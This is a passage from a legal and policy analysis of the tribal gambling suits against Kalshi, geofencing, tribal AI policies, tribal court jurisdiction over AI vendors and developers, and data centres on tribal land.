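Her second reason was that UIGEA is newer than IGRA and deals specifically with the internet. She concluded that UIGEA governs online gambling that crosses a boundary, while IGRA governs gambling that takes place entirely on tribal land. UIGEA's definition of a bet excludes transactions on a CFTC-regulated exchange. On this reading, IGRA did not apply to Kalshi's transactions because they crossed a boundary, and UIGEA did not prohibit them because they were not legally bets. Corley acknowledged that Kalshi "may have found a way around prohibitions on interstate gambling". She thought the tribes would have to take their objection to the CFTC.

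### The Ho-Chunk ruling

Six months later, Judge William Conley of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin disagreed with most of this reasoning. The Ho-Chunk Nation had sued because people could use Kalshi on its trust land. Kalshi did not appear to dispute that its sports contracts were Class III gaming or that it had no permission from the Nation. It argued that it did business from a New York headquarters with servers in Ohio, and that IGRA covers only physical gambling halls on reservations.

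In his ruling of 11 May 2026, Conley held that under *Bay Mills*, gambling takes place where the bettor is, so a bet from a phone on the Nation's land is gambling on Indian lands. He cited *Iipay*, a case a tribe had lost, for the same rule. He also noted that other federal gambling laws consider both where a bet begins and where it arrives.

Kalshi also argued that IGRA only lets tribes and states sue each other for breaking a compact. Conley found nothing in the Act to support that limit. He reasoned that a compact is more than a private contract, because two governments negotiate it, a federal official approves it and it governs all Class III gaming on the tribe's land. The Nation's compact expressly bars anyone but the tribe from running Class III games, and it incorporates the tribe's gaming code, which forbids privately owned gambling operations. That wording distinguished the case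 from the California case. A tribe that expects outside companies to offer services online on its land would benefit from mentioning them in its codes and agreements.

UIGEA did not help Kalshi either. Conley read it as a law about payments that does not legalize any gambling, and Congress specified in the statute that it does not alter IGRA.

Kalshi's last argument was that the CFTC has exclusive authority over "swaps", a class of financial contract that includes some payments tied to future events. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, had accepted that argument against state gambling regulators in April 2026. Conley replied that displacing tribal authority under a federal statute is different from displacing state law. Courts do not lightly assume that Congress means to undermine tribal self-government, and Congress had not mentioned IGRA when it gave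 the CFTC its powers. He also noted the odd result that, if bets on sport were swaps, every ordinary bookmaker would have to move to a registered exchange, because federal law generally requires the public to trade swaps on one.

The Nation had a strong legal claim, but Conley refused to order Kalshi to stop during the case because the Nation had not shown that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. It had offered no figures for lost visitors or revenue at its casinos and had not identified any customer who had switched to Kalshi. Conley accepted that the harm to the Nation's sovereignty might be significant but did not find it immediate enough.

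That part of the ruling is hard on tribes. Interference with a government's authority is an injury that money cannot repair, and Kalshi could more easily find out than the Nation how many people were betting from the Nation's land. Conley seems to have recognised this gap in information, because he "strongly encouraged" Kalshi to keep records of where bets came from. He dismissed the Nation's racketeering claim because Kalshi had operated openly and with a plausible legal argument. He also dismissed the Nation's complaint about advertisements that called sports betting on Kalshi legal in all 50 states, treating them as opinions about unsettled law.

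### Two appeals court rulings in 2026

The Ninth Circuit first dealt with Kalshi after the company sued Nevada's gambling regulators, who had told it to stop. In *KalshiEX, LLC v. Assad* (Nelson and Lee, 2026), decided on 28 August, the court held that Kalshi was unlikely to show that its sports contracts were swaps beyond Nevada's control. Turtle Talk's *Ninth Circuit holds that Kalshi unlikely to succeed on claim* (2026) quotes the opinion's main point, that Congress "did not take a wrecking ball" to decades of federal, state and tribal gambling rules when it defined a swap.

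The decision put the Ninth Circuit in direct conflict with the Third, as the law firm Proskauer explains in *Hedge or Bet*. The ruling was fairly narrow, however. The court sent the question of election contracts back to the trial judge. *Ninth Circuit Ruling Casts Uncertainty Over Prediction Markets for Sports Event Contracts*, by the law firm Manatt, stresses that the judges assessed only Kalshi's chances of winning. It also notes that they left open whether Congress itself banned gambling contracts from these exchanges or merely allowed the CFTC to ban them. If Congress merely allowed a ban, the agency could drop it.

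In a separate opinion, Judge Kenneth Lee mentioned tribes' historical role in regulating sports gambling. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) considers this mention helpful to tribal regulators, but Nevada's case did not involve Indian lands. By then at least eight tribes had sued prediction markets, according to the trade site Tribal Gaming (2026). The Ninth Circuit had not yet ruled on whether IGRA covers a user who is on a reservation.

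In July, Kalshi's lawyer told the judges hearing the appeal from Corley's decision that IGRA had "not once" been used to sue a company unconnected with a tribe or state (O'Boyle, 2026, *Kalshi Lawyer*). On 16 September, the appeals court nevertheless ruled three to nothing that Blue Lake and Chicken Ranch should have had their injunction. Judge Margaret McKeown wrote that each contract was "an act of placing a bet or wager" (Stempel, 2026, *US appeals court blocks Kalshi from offering event contracts*). Neither the Secretary's rules nor the tribes' gaming ordinances had authorised anyone outside the tribes to take such bets.

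Corley had looked for words that prohibited Kalshi and found none, whereas McKeown, on appeal, looked for words that permitted it. Her approach fits IGRA better, because the Act makes Class III gambling on Indian lands lawful only if a tribe has authorised it. She also reasoned that the exemption in UIGEA does not help Kalshi, because a law that does not cover the company's contracts cannot displace IGRA, which does. Law360's *9th Circ. Greenlights Blocking Kalshi Contracts On Tribal Land* quotes the appeals court's remark that "this is the 'stuff' of sports betting", which echoes *Bay Mills*.

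Twenty-seven states and Washington, D.C. had supported the tribes. States and tribes often oppose each other in gambling cases, but here both stood to lose if a federal licence allowed a company to ignore local law.

### Court orders and the CFTC's guidance

*Kalshi Denied Ninth Circuit Rehearing and Enjoined on Tribal Land* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit later refused to rehear the Nevada case. On 4 November 2026, Corley granted Blue Lake and Chicken Ranch the order she had refused a year earlier, barring Kalshi from offering sports contracts on their lands during the lawsuit.

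The next day the CFTC told exchanges that they generally cannot restrict customers based on their location within the United States. Oxendine (2026) reports in *Indian Gaming Prediction Markets and Legal Challenges* that the agency based this on a duty to give all eligible traders impartial access. Its chairman, Michael Selig, said that derivatives markets must work uniformly across the country. Exchanges had 30 days to remove geographic limits that broke the rule or explain why they could not.

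On 23 November, a federal judge in New Mexico ordered Kalshi to stop offering sports contracts on land belonging to four tribes: the Sandia, Pojoaque and Isleta Pueblos and the Mescalero Apache. Judge Margaret Strickland gave the company 14 days to comply, by location blocking or other means, and left existing bets in place. Kalshi had argued that tribes cannot enforce gaming laws against a non-member company operating outside their lands (Oxendine, 2026, *Four New Mexico tribes secure court order blocking Kalshi sports contracts*). Strickland found the tribes likely to win under IGRA.

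Kalshi's deadline for explaining or removing geographic limits thus fell on about 5 December, and its deadline for blocking users on the four tribes' lands in New Mexico two days later. The two requirements conflict less than they appear to, because an agency's guidance cannot cancel a court order and the CFTC said it would consider the circumstances of each case. A court order is about as good an explanation as an exchange could give. The guidance matters more in places like Wisconsin, where no judge has ordered blocking. An exchange that might have blocked a reservation there voluntarily now has a reason not to.

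All these orders are preliminary, and the appeals courts disagree about whether sports contracts are swaps. Many analysts expect the Supreme Court to decide who regulates prediction markets, according to Stempel. A ruling that sports contracts are swaps would not automatically defeat the tribes, since they rely on a separate federal statute, but it would remove much of the support they draw from the Nevada decision.

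### How location blocking works

To block users by location (geofencing), a company needs an estimate of where each device is and a digital map of the boundary. Its software refuses a transaction if the estimated location is inside the boundary. Most errors come from the location estimate.

The crudest method uses the device's IP address, the number that identifies its internet connection. Commercial databases that match these addresses to places are usually right about the country but often wrong about the town, partly because mobile networks send traffic from a wide area through a few gateways. A user can also hide the address with a virtual private network, which relays the connection through another place.

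A phone's satellite positioning is usually accurate to a few metres under open sky. Matching nearby Wi-Fi networks against a database often locates the phone to within tens of metres in a town, while mobile masts may give only a rough position in the countryside, where many reservations are. Users can install software that reports a false position, so licensed betting apps look for signs of tampering and recheck the location during a session.

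A phone normally reports its position as a point with a margin of error. When that margin crosses a boundary, the company must either block everyone who might be on tribal land, which turns away some people outside it, or block only those who are clearly on it, which lets some people inside keep betting. How much error either choice causes depends on the size and shape of the land. The table compares an imaginary reservation 20 kilometres square with a separate parcel of trust land 400 metres square, or about 40 acres.

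| Land | Margin of error | Extra area blocked if the company blocks when in doubt | Tribal land left open if it allows when in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reservation, 20 km square | 50 m | 1% | 1% |
| Reservation, 20 km square | 500 m | 10% | 10% |
| Parcel, 400 m square | 50 m | 55% | 44% |
| Parcel, 400 m square | 500 m | 990% | 100% |

Blocking therefore works well on a large, compact reservation. On a small parcel with a poor signal, a cautious company would block the parcel plus a surrounding area about ten times its size, and a lenient one would block nobody. The Ho-Chunk Nation's scattered trust land is much closer to the second case. Even the cautious rule misses some people, because the margin of error reported by Android phones has only a 68% chance of containing the user.

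The legal boundary can also be uncertain. Under IGRA, at least, a company can follow a reservation's outer boundary regardless of who owns each plot, but courts are still deciding whether the Osage reservation exists. If courts apply the boundaries recognised after *McGirt* to gambling, a geofence in eastern Oklahoma would enclose most of Tulsa.

Les Marston, a lawyer for the California tribes, told Reuters that Kalshi could have blocked access from their lands for "a few million dollars". He has an interest in giving a low figure, but it is plausible because licensed betting companies already check locations along state borders. Blocking would also reduce privacy, because a company has to collect precise locations from everyone nearby, including the tribe's own members, to find out who is on a reservation.

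### What carries over to a chatbot

Suppose a tribal council forbids chatbots to imitate certain ceremonial songs for people on its reservation, and a company in San Francisco ignores the ban. The company would probably first argue that its computers are in another state. The gambling rulings give the tribe a good reply, because Kalshi made the same argument about New York and Ohio and lost. Requesting and reading a song at home on the reservation seems much like placing a bet there.

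The tribe could also cite the California and New Mexico orders to show that a local remedy is practical. Those orders stop one kind of contract on particular tribes' lands and do not affect the rest of Kalshi's business. A court could likewise order an AI company to switch off one feature on one reservation if it found that the company was breaking a law that applied there.

Conley's reasoning on federal power might also help tribes. If Congress barred states from regulating AI and did not mention tribes, a company might argue that the ban applied to tribes too. The tribe could answer that courts expect Congress to be explicit before it takes away tribal authority, though that answer protects only authority the tribe already has.

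### What does not carry over

The rulings depend on IGRA, and no comparable statute covers AI. The Act bans unauthorised casino-style gambling on Indian lands and lets tribes sue in federal court to stop it. The tribes suing Kalshi therefore had to show little more than unauthorised gambling on their land. Federal law does not require a company to get a tribe's permission to offer a chatbot. The company in San Francisco would repeat Kalshi's argument that tribes cannot regulate a distant non-member, and this time the tribe would have to satisfy *Montana*. The tribe could cite a member's paid subscription as a consensual relationship. If the user were a non-member on fee land, the tribe would have to rely on whatever harm the songs did to it. The geofence might then have to follow individual parcels, including many as small as the one in the table.

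A chatbot's service is also harder to locate than gambling. In *Bay Mills* and the cases that followed it, judges were interpreting the words "gaming activity", and gambling has an obvious central act. A chatbot's answer involves a request on the reservation, a calculation in a data centre and training that finished months earlier. A judge could treat the request like a bet, but the gambling cases do not require this.

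Tribes' claims are weakest over training. If a service takes place where its user is, then work done far from the user takes place elsewhere. This rule does not help a tribe that objects to a developer copying its recordings, and the developer could even cite *Iipay* to argue that training is like the off-site running of a game. Under the same ruling, a tribe that hosts a company's servers could set conditions for the company on its land, but hosting would not extend the tribe's AI rules to users in Los Angeles. After *West Flagler*, the more promising route would be an agreement with the state, backed by a change in state law.

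Blocking is also a less attractive remedy for AI than for gambling. A tribe with a casino benefits when people on its land cannot use a rival's app, but blocking a chatbot takes a tool away from the tribe's own students and clinics. A council would often prefer the company to correct the model or pay for the data, but none of the Kalshi orders makes a company change its product. The company may not yield to the threat of blocking either, since a few thousand users on a reservation matter little to a service with hundreds of millions.

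Often the developer could not carry out the block by itself, because businesses build apps on large models and send users' requests from their own servers. A question from a phone on the Navajo Nation may reach the model's developer from a server in Virginia, with no sign of where the user is. A court would have to order the business that runs the app to carry out the block or to pass on each user's location.

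A tribe seeking an injunction would need better evidence than the Ho-Chunk Nation had. If a chatbot teaches children words that do not exist in their language, money may not repair the harm, so that harm is a stronger basis for an injunction than lost casino revenue. But a judge like Conley would want dated examples of the errors and some proof that learners on the reservation had relied on them.

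## Tribal AI policies, codes and the reach of tribal courts, 2024 to 2026

AI has no federal statute like the gambling law behind the Kalshi orders, so a tribe has to write its own rules and then persuade a court that they apply to outsiders. So far, most tribal rules on AI apply to the tribes' own staff.

### The Cherokee Nation's AI policy

The Cherokee Nation in Oklahoma was among the first tribes to adopt rules on AI. On 9 October 2024 its principal chief, Chuck Hoskin Jr., issued an executive order on data sovereignty with ten objectives, including reviewing generative AI and defining Cherokee data sovereignty. A task force of nine officials reported in June 2025, according to the Cherokee Nation's *Data Sovereignty and Governance Task Force* page.

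Starr, Bunch and colleagues wrote in *Report of the Artificial Intelligence, Data Sovereignty, and Cybersecurity Task Force* that some Cherokee Nation staff were already using AI programs to take notes, without any assurance that the makers respected the Nation's sovereignty or protected its data. They recommended a questionnaire for vendors and a committee to approve AI tools. Vendors would have to disclose their data sources and privacy measures, explain any decisions that their algorithms influence, and describe the worst realistic outcome and how they would prevent it. The suggested minimum questions do not expressly cover whether a vendor will train its own models on Cherokee data, though the committee can add questions.

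The task force also wanted every department to put a citizen's tribal ID number on every record about that person. This would help the Nation find and control its data, but a common number also makes leaked records easier to link.

Cherokee Nation Principal Chief Chuck Hoskin Jr. signed the AI policy on 21 August 2025. Anadisgoi, the Nation's news site, lists the approved uses as summarising public information, brainstorming, drafting communications and writing code. The policy forbids using AI without a quality review, and a new committee can approve, restrict or ban any tool. Any application that involves the Cherokee language needs the support and participation of fluent speakers, which gives them a say before release. Te Hiku's language specialists had a similar say when they rejected a speech recogniser that handled their dialect badly.

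The rule on fluent speakers does not apply to a company that builds a Cherokee chatbot without the Nation's involvement, or to the two other federally recognised Cherokee tribes, the United Keetoowah Band and the Eastern Band.

Marketplace's *How tribal governments are exploring AI use and regulation* (2025) reports that the policy encourages staff to use a secure, closed-source model. "Closed-source" only means that the developer keeps the model's inner workings private, so protecting the Nation's data depends on a contract that stops the developer from keeping the data or training on it. Running an open model on the Nation's own computers could protect the data at least as well.

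### Whether any tribe has an AI statute

As of September 2025, no federally recognised tribe was believed to have a law regulating the risks of AI, according to *Tribal Nations and AI Governance* (Fitzpatrick, 2025), a University of Oklahoma survey. The survey covered statutes but not policies or executive orders, so it did not count the Cherokee policy. Fitzpatrick's colleague Cox repeated the finding that November in *AI in a Tribal Context* (2025).

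It probably still held in December 2026, with one partial exception. On 7 March 2026 the Seminole Nation of Oklahoma's council voted 24 to 0 for a moratorium on hyperscale data centres and "the advancement of generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) technology" within its territory, as quoted in Native News Online's *First Tribal Council to Block Data Center Development on Tribal Lands*. The data centre part is fairly specific, but "advancement" could mean anything from building a model to using one on a phone. The Northern Cheyenne ban of October 2026 concerns data centres, according to Buffalo's Fire's *Data center developments banned by Northern Cheyenne Tribal Council* (2026).

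The Navajo Nation has chosen a policy statement on AI. The Navajo Nation Council's *An Action Relating to the Naabik’íyáti’ Committee* (2026), a bill posted in July 2026, proposed the statement and an AI working group. The committee evidently adopted the proposal, because a November bill in the Council's *Legislation 2026* (2026) would appoint a council member to the group under a committee resolution. Such a statement can guide the Nation's departments and prepare for legislation, but a company would not normally break the law by ignoring it.

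A tribe without an AI statute may still have laws that cover AI. If its research code requires approval for studies of its members, a scientist who uses software to do the analysis still needs that approval. The same goes for laws on business licences, privacy and fraud.

### Codes, contracts, easements and registration

Leeds and colleagues propose four kinds of tribal law for digital activity and think most tribes could have basic versions within a year. The four are meant to work together, since a strong code is of little use if the tribe signs a contract waiving it.

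**Codes** state what and whom the tribe regulates. Leeds and colleagues advise starting with civil rules on health and financial data, because judges easily understand why those need protection. Their model standards forbid anyone to use the tribe's languages, ceremonies, songs or traditional knowledge as AI training data without the council's explicit approval and an agreement to share benefits. When software helps decide who gets health care, schooling, jobs or other essential services, the standards also require human oversight and a clear explanation to the people affected.

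**Contracts** bind particular companies. Under the model health-technology clause, the tribe owns all data in the system, including aggregated data and "derivative works or insights". The vendor may use the data only to provide the service, unless the council consents in writing. Using the data to improve products requires a separate benefit-sharing agreement, so a vendor could not lawfully train its next model on patients' records without one. However, the clause does not expressly require a vendor that breaches this term to destroy the model. The tribe can audit the vendor every three months, though an audit of data handling may not show what a model learned.

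Easements let a company put cables or towers on tribal land while reserving the tribe's power to regulate them. Leeds and colleagues also suggest codes that treat the radio spectrum over a reservation as a tribal resource. Such codes would be hard to enforce because the Federal Communications Commission licenses the spectrum.

**Business registration** would apply to companies with a large digital presence in tribal territory as well as those with a building there. A company that registers learns which laws the tribe expects it to follow, and the tribe learns whom to contact, tax or sue. Registration gives the tribe some evidence of consent, though a distant company that doubts the tribe's power over it may not register.

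### When a company would come under a digital code

Leeds and colleagues suggest that a code should apply to any entity that collects data from 25 or more tribal citizens, does more than $50,000 a year of digital commerce within tribal territory, or stores any of the tribal government's data.

The 25-citizen threshold works very differently for large and small tribes. The Cherokee Nation has about 470,000 citizens, roughly one in every 720 people in the United States. If a website's American users were a random sample of the population, it would need about 18,000 of them to reach 25 Cherokee citizens, but about 13 million to reach 25 citizens of a tribe of 650, the size of the Havasupai in 2010. The Cherokee version would therefore cover many small businesses across the country, most of which would not know they had Cherokee customers. A federal court would be unlikely to accept that this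 alone made them subject to Cherokee law, because jurisdiction under *Montana* depends on a company's dealings and conduct.

The $50,000 threshold is easier to defend because it counts only business within tribal territory. A chatbot that costs $20 a month would exceed it with 209 subscribers on the reservation. Subscribers who are tribal members would also give the tribe an argument under *Montana*'s first exception. Free services would not meet this threshold, however many people used them. The third trigger is the strongest where the company stores government data under a contract with the tribe. It is much weaker if the company received the data through a federal agency.

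### An AI vendor at a tribal clinic

Cox reports that the Reno-Sparks tribal health centre in Nevada uses AI to automate its charts. Suppose another tribe's clinic, on trust land, pays a Texas company to turn recordings of appointments into medical notes. The company then trains a commercial model on the recordings, and the tribe sues it in tribal court.

The contract is a consensual relationship of the kind *Montana* recognises, but the dispute also has to arise from the contract. In *Strate v. A-1 Contractors* (1997), a company doing landscaping work for a tribe was involved in a road accident on the reservation, and the other driver sued in tribal court. The Supreme Court held that the landscaping contract did not give the tribal court jurisdiction, because the driver was not a party to it and the accident had nothing to do with it. In the clinic's case, the claim is much closer to the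 contract, because the company got the recordings under that contract and broke its terms.

A company's relationship with a tribe can also give tribal courts jurisdiction over harms that no contract mentions. A 13-year-old Choctaw boy, placed in a Dollar General store on trust land in Mississippi through the tribe's job-training programme, said the manager had molested him. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit let him sue the company in tribal court because the company had agreed to take part in the programme. In *Dollar General v. Mississippi Band of Choctaw Indians* (2016), the Supreme Court split four to four, which left that ruling in place without setting a national precedent. A patient harmed because the Texas company's software recorded the wrong dose could make a similar argument.

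The company might reply that none of its employees had ever visited the reservation, as an insurer argued in *Lexington Insurance Co. v. Smith* (2024). The Suquamish Tribe in Washington State had insured its property with Lexington and sued in tribal court after the insurer refused to pay for losses during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Ninth Circuit held that insuring businesses and property on tribal land was conduct on that land, though the insurer had no staff there. The court later refused to rehear the case, with several judges dissenting.

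Other courts interpret tribal jurisdiction more narrowly. In *Jackson v. Payday Financial* (2014), the Seventh Circuit, which covers Wisconsin, held that a tribal court could not hear claims involving people who had borrowed online from a lender on a reservation in South Dakota. The borrowers had applied from Illinois and done nothing on the reservation. The clinic could distinguish that case because the Texas company's software records patients on tribal land, but a tribe in Wisconsin should expect more resistance than one in Washington.

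The tribe's case for jurisdiction would also be stronger if the vendor kept equipment on the premises. In *Water Wheel Camp Recreational Area v. LaRance* (2011), a company had leased tribal land on the Colorado River for a resort and refused to leave when the lease expired. The Ninth Circuit held that a tribe's power to exclude non-members from its own land includes the power to regulate them there, and that the tribe need not satisfy *Montana* unless the state has strong competing interests. Some other appeals courts apply *Montana* on tribal land too. A vendor with microphones and a server in the clinic is more like the resort company than a vendor that only receives files is.

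The tribe could still lose the right to have disputes heard in its own court by signing the vendor's standard contract. If the contract requires all disputes to go to a court in Delaware, judges will usually enforce that requirement.

### Sensors over fee land

Suppose a non-member owns a farm on fee land inside the reservation and hires a firm to fly camera drones over it. The firm sells the images to a developer training a model to recognise crops and terrain. The tribe has no agreement with anyone involved, so it has to show that the flights threaten its political integrity, economic security, health or welfare.

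That is difficult because the Supreme Court wrote in *Plains Commerce Bank v. Long Family Land & Cattle Co.* (2008) that the conduct must do more than injure the tribe and must "imperil the subsistence" of the community. Photographs of a neighbour's wheat do not meet that standard. The tribe would have a better case if the cameras also captured burial sites or the community's water system on adjoining trust land, especially if it could show that looters had used such images before.

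The exception still has some force. In *United States v. Cooley* (2021), the justices unanimously relied on it to let a tribal police officer stop and search a non-Indian on a public highway through the Crow reservation. But the officer had found a man with watery eyes and guns in his truck, a much more immediate danger than any posed by an image in a dataset.

A contract with the firm on some other matter, such as mapping the tribe's forests, would not by itself give the tribe authority over the firm's other flights, because the Supreme Court held in *Atkinson* that a relationship in one area does not give a tribe authority in another. The contract should therefore cover every flight the firm makes inside the reservation. The tribe can also refuse take-offs and landings on trust land. A general ban on flying over the reservation would be riskier, because the Federal Aviation Administration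 controls the airspace.

### A distant developer and an archive

A developer in Virginia that copies a tribe's recordings from a university website is the hardest for a tribal court to reach, because it has no contract with the tribe and does the copying and training off the reservation.

The nearest precedent for a tribal court claim against an AI developer is *Hornell Brewing Co. v. Rosebud Sioux Tribal Court* (1998). In the 1990s the estate of Crazy Horse, the Lakota leader, sued brewers in the tribal court for using his name on a malt liquor. The Eighth Circuit held that the tribal court lacked jurisdiction because the brewers had made and sold the drink outside the reservation. Their advertising on the internet did not count as using tribal land, and the harm to Crazy Horse's descendants on the reservation did not change the result. A developer working outside a reservation could make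 the same argument if a storyteller's grandchildren sued in tribal court over the use of the stories in training data.

Login terms that ban training would better support the tribe's jurisdiction if the tribe hosted the archive on its own land and required users to accept tribal law and the tribal court's jurisdiction. A developer that logged in would then have agreed to deal with the tribe, and *Lexington* suggests that the developer would not need to visit tribal land in person. These measures would not help with copies already in a university's collection.

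A tribe could also regulate the finished product. The model standards drafted by Leeds and colleagues apply to AI systems "operating within our jurisdiction". Read literally, that could cover a company that sells a model on the reservation after training it in Virginia, though not the training itself. The tribe could allow such sales only if the developer had permission to use the tribe's recordings. The European Union similarly requires companies that put general-purpose models on its market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, wherever they trained the models.

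The tribe would still have to show jurisdiction over the sale under *Montana*, and a developer could withdraw from the reservation without changing the model. The condition would work best when the tribe is the customer, because it can refuse to buy.

### Why the tribal court usually goes first

A company facing a claim in tribal court will often want a federal judge to stop the case immediately. The Supreme Court has made that difficult since *National Farmers Union Insurance Cos. v. Crow Tribe* (1985). It held that the limits of a tribal court's power over non-members are a matter of federal law, which federal judges can decide, but that the tribal court should normally consider the question first. This respects tribal self-government and gives the federal judge a record of the facts. For a company, the usual sequence is:

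1. It asks the tribal court to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction.
2. If the court refuses, the company appeals within the tribal system.
3. If it loses there, it can ask a federal court to decide whether the tribe had jurisdiction. The federal judge decides the legal question afresh but generally accepts the tribal court's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong.
4. If the tribal court had jurisdiction, the federal court does not retry the rest of the case.

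Lexington followed this route and lost at each stage. A company that ignores the tribal court instead risks a judgment in its absence.

The exceptions let a company go straight to federal court if the tribal case is meant to harass it, if a federal law expressly forbids tribal jurisdiction, or if it has no adequate chance to object in tribal court. It can also do so when *Montana* plainly rules out jurisdiction and more tribal proceedings would only cause delay. The developer in Virginia would rely on that last exception and might well succeed. The clinic's vendor would probably have to start in tribal court, unless its contract named another court.

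### Enforcing a tribal judgment elsewhere

If the tribe wins but the company has no property on the reservation, the tribe has to go to another court to collect the money. The U.S. Constitution requires each state to honour other states' judgments, but most courts do not apply that duty to tribal judgments. Federal courts instead rely on comity, the respect they give to foreign judgments.

In *Wilson v. Marchington* (1997), the Ninth Circuit held that a federal court will not enforce a tribal judgment unless the tribal court had jurisdiction and gave the defendant due process. Judges can also refuse for other reasons, such as fraud. A Blackfeet woman had won damages in tribal court after a crash on a federal highway, but she could not collect because, under *Strate*, the tribal court had lacked jurisdiction over the accident.

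States have their own rules for recognising tribal court judgments. Wisconsin gives judgments of its tribes' courts the same respect as other states' judgments if those courts meet certain standards. Oklahoma does the same for tribes that honour Oklahoma's judgments. California has a statutory procedure for tribal money judgments, but a defendant can object that the tribal court had no jurisdiction. California's procedure matters because so many AI companies have their headquarters there.

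A tribe that sued the Virginia developer in tribal court would therefore have to defend that court's jurisdiction again when it tried to collect the judgment. The clinic has an easier remedy because it can stop paying its vendor.

Leeds and colleagues suggest that vendors will often accept tribal law if the contract also provides for fair arbitration. Courts readily enforce arbitrators' awards, but in the case Leeds and colleagues cite, *C & L Enterprises v. Citizen Band Potawatomi Indian Tribe* (2001), the Supreme Court held that the tribe had waived its sovereign immunity by signing a contract with an arbitration clause. A tribe that agrees to arbitration should therefore keep the waiver narrow.

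### Federal action against state AI laws

In May 2025 the U.S. House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Donald Trump directed the Justice Department by executive order to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that kept burdensome ones.

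Neither measure was aimed at tribes. The House ban covered any "State or political subdivision thereof", and a tribe is neither. An executive order alone cannot cancel a tribe's law, and some legal theories that the Justice Department might use against a state would not work against a tribe. For example, the constitutional rule against state laws that unduly burden trade between states applies to states, not tribes.

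Congress could easily write a broader ban. In *Lac du Flambeau Band v. Coughlin* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the Bankruptcy Code removes tribes' immunity even though the Code never mentions them, because it covers any "other foreign or domestic government". A law that stopped "any government" from regulating AI might therefore cover tribes. Tribes would need to check its definitions, since some federal statutes also treat them as states for particular purposes.

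A congressional ban on AI regulation that covered only states would still affect Native people. Fitzpatrick describes a Colorado law passed in 2024 that required users of high-risk AI to take reasonable steps against discrimination. If Congress overrode any such state protection, a tribal citizen in Denver would lose it, and her tribe could do little to replace it. On a reservation, a tribal code might become the only local AI law, which would make such codes more valuable but also give companies a reason to ask Congress to override them.

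### When general federal laws bind tribes

Many federal laws regulate businesses or employers without mentioning tribes. In *Federal Power Commission v. Tuscarora Indian Nation* (1960), the Supreme Court said that a general statute covering all persons includes Indians and their property. The Ninth Circuit later recognised three exceptions. Such a law does not apply to a tribe if it would interfere with purely internal tribal matters, if it would override treaty rights, or if there is proof that Congress did not mean to include tribes.

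Under that test, much depends on what the tribe uses AI for. Software that checks family trees for tribal enrolment concerns an internal matter, but a tribal business that uses AI to approve loans for customers nationwide is in a much weaker position. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit held that federal consumer finance law covered tribally owned online lenders.

The Tenth Circuit, which covers Oklahoma and New Mexico, gives tribes more freedom when they act as governments. In 2002 it upheld a pueblo's law against compulsory union fees, reasoning that Congress had not clearly taken away the pueblo's power to pass it. A tribe in New Mexico could use that ruling to defend an AI code against a federal statute that didn't mention tribes, but not if the code clearly conflicted with federal law.

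### Outsiders who have no vote

The main objection to tribal power over AI companies is that non-members cannot vote in tribal elections. In *Plains Commerce*, the Supreme Court wrote that non-members "have no part in tribal government" and therefore concluded that a tribe may fairly impose its laws on them only if they consent, expressly or by their actions. Even then, the rules must protect the tribe's interests in self-government, internal relations or control of its land.

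Companies also complain that they may not know what tribal law requires. Justice David Souter made a similar point in *Nevada v. Hicks* (2001), noting that tribal law can rest on unwritten custom and be hard for an outsider to discover. A national AI service could in theory face 575 different codes. The Bill of Rights does not bind tribes. The Indian Civil Rights Act requires them to provide due process, but a company that thinks a tribal court has denied it due process usually has to raise the complaint in that court.

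Consent is a better answer to the objection that outside companies have no vote in the tribe, because the clinic's vendor could read the tribe's code and then raise its price or turn down the work. Supporters can also point out that a Texas company has no vote in California but must obey California law when it does business there. However, that company can ask the U.S. Supreme Court to review a California ruling that violates its constitutional rights, and it has no such appeal from a tribal court on the merits of a case.

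The fear that tribal courts are biased against non-members has less support. Bethany Berger, a law professor, examined decades of Navajo appeals in a 2005 article and found that non-members won about as often as they lost. Appeals are not a random sample of disputes, and the Navajo Nation has one of the most developed tribal court systems, so the result may not hold for a tribe with a single part-time judge.

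Tribes can solve much of the notice problem by publishing their codes online. Basing those codes on shared model codes, as Leeds and colleagues recommend, could make it easier for a company to comply with many tribes' codes at once, much as online shops use software to handle thousands of local sales taxes. The developer in Virginia could still fairly object that it never agreed to tribal law. The tribe could reply that it never agreed to the copying, but under *Montana* only the developer's consent counts.

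## Data centres and surveillance systems on Indigenous land, 2019 to 2026

A company needs a lease to build a data centre on trust land, so it has to deal with the tribe, whereas a developer elsewhere can train a model on the tribe's recordings without doing so. Since late 2025, several tribes have used their control over leases to refuse hyperscale data centres, the very large facilities that train and run AI models. They have much less power when the site is fee land or lies just outside the reservation.

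### A tribe's powers over a data centre

Developers normally lease trust land because it cannot be sold without federal consent. The tribe must agree to the lease, and in most cases the Secretary of the Interior must approve it, usually after a federal environmental review. Under the HEARTH Act of 2012, a tribe can write its own leasing rules, including an environmental review process. Once the Secretary has approved the rules, the tribe can sign leases without seeking approval for each one. A business lease under the Act can run for 25 years, with two renewals of 25 years each.

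As a landlord, a tribe can demand terms that it might struggle to impose as a regulator, such as a cap on water use or a share of revenue. *AI Data Centers and Tribes* (Fitzpatrick, 2026) suggests that contracts or permits could also cover data sovereignty. For example, a tribe might ban anyone from using the building to train models on its language recordings. But an operator that rents space to other companies often cannot see what they are computing.

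The other powers vary with the land:

| Power | Trust land | Non-member fee land on the reservation | Outside the reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a lease, power line or fibre cable | Yes | No | No |
| Zone the site | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Tax the company | Yes, though the state may tax it too | Rarely | No |
| Set water-quality standards | Yes, with federal approval | Often, with federal approval | Sometimes, if the discharge flows onto the reservation |
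| Defend the tribe's water rights | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Tribal water rights come from *Winters v. United States* (1908), in which the Supreme Court held that creating a reservation reserved enough water for its purposes. The right generally dates from the reservation's creation, so in a drought it takes priority over the rights of a city that began pumping later. But many tribes have never had their share quantified. In 2023 the Court ruled five to four that the Navajo Nation's 1868 treaty does not oblige the United States to take active steps to secure water for the tribe. A tribe can therefore have an old, legally strong right but lack the water to supply a data centre, or the measurements to prove that a neighbour's wells are draining its share.

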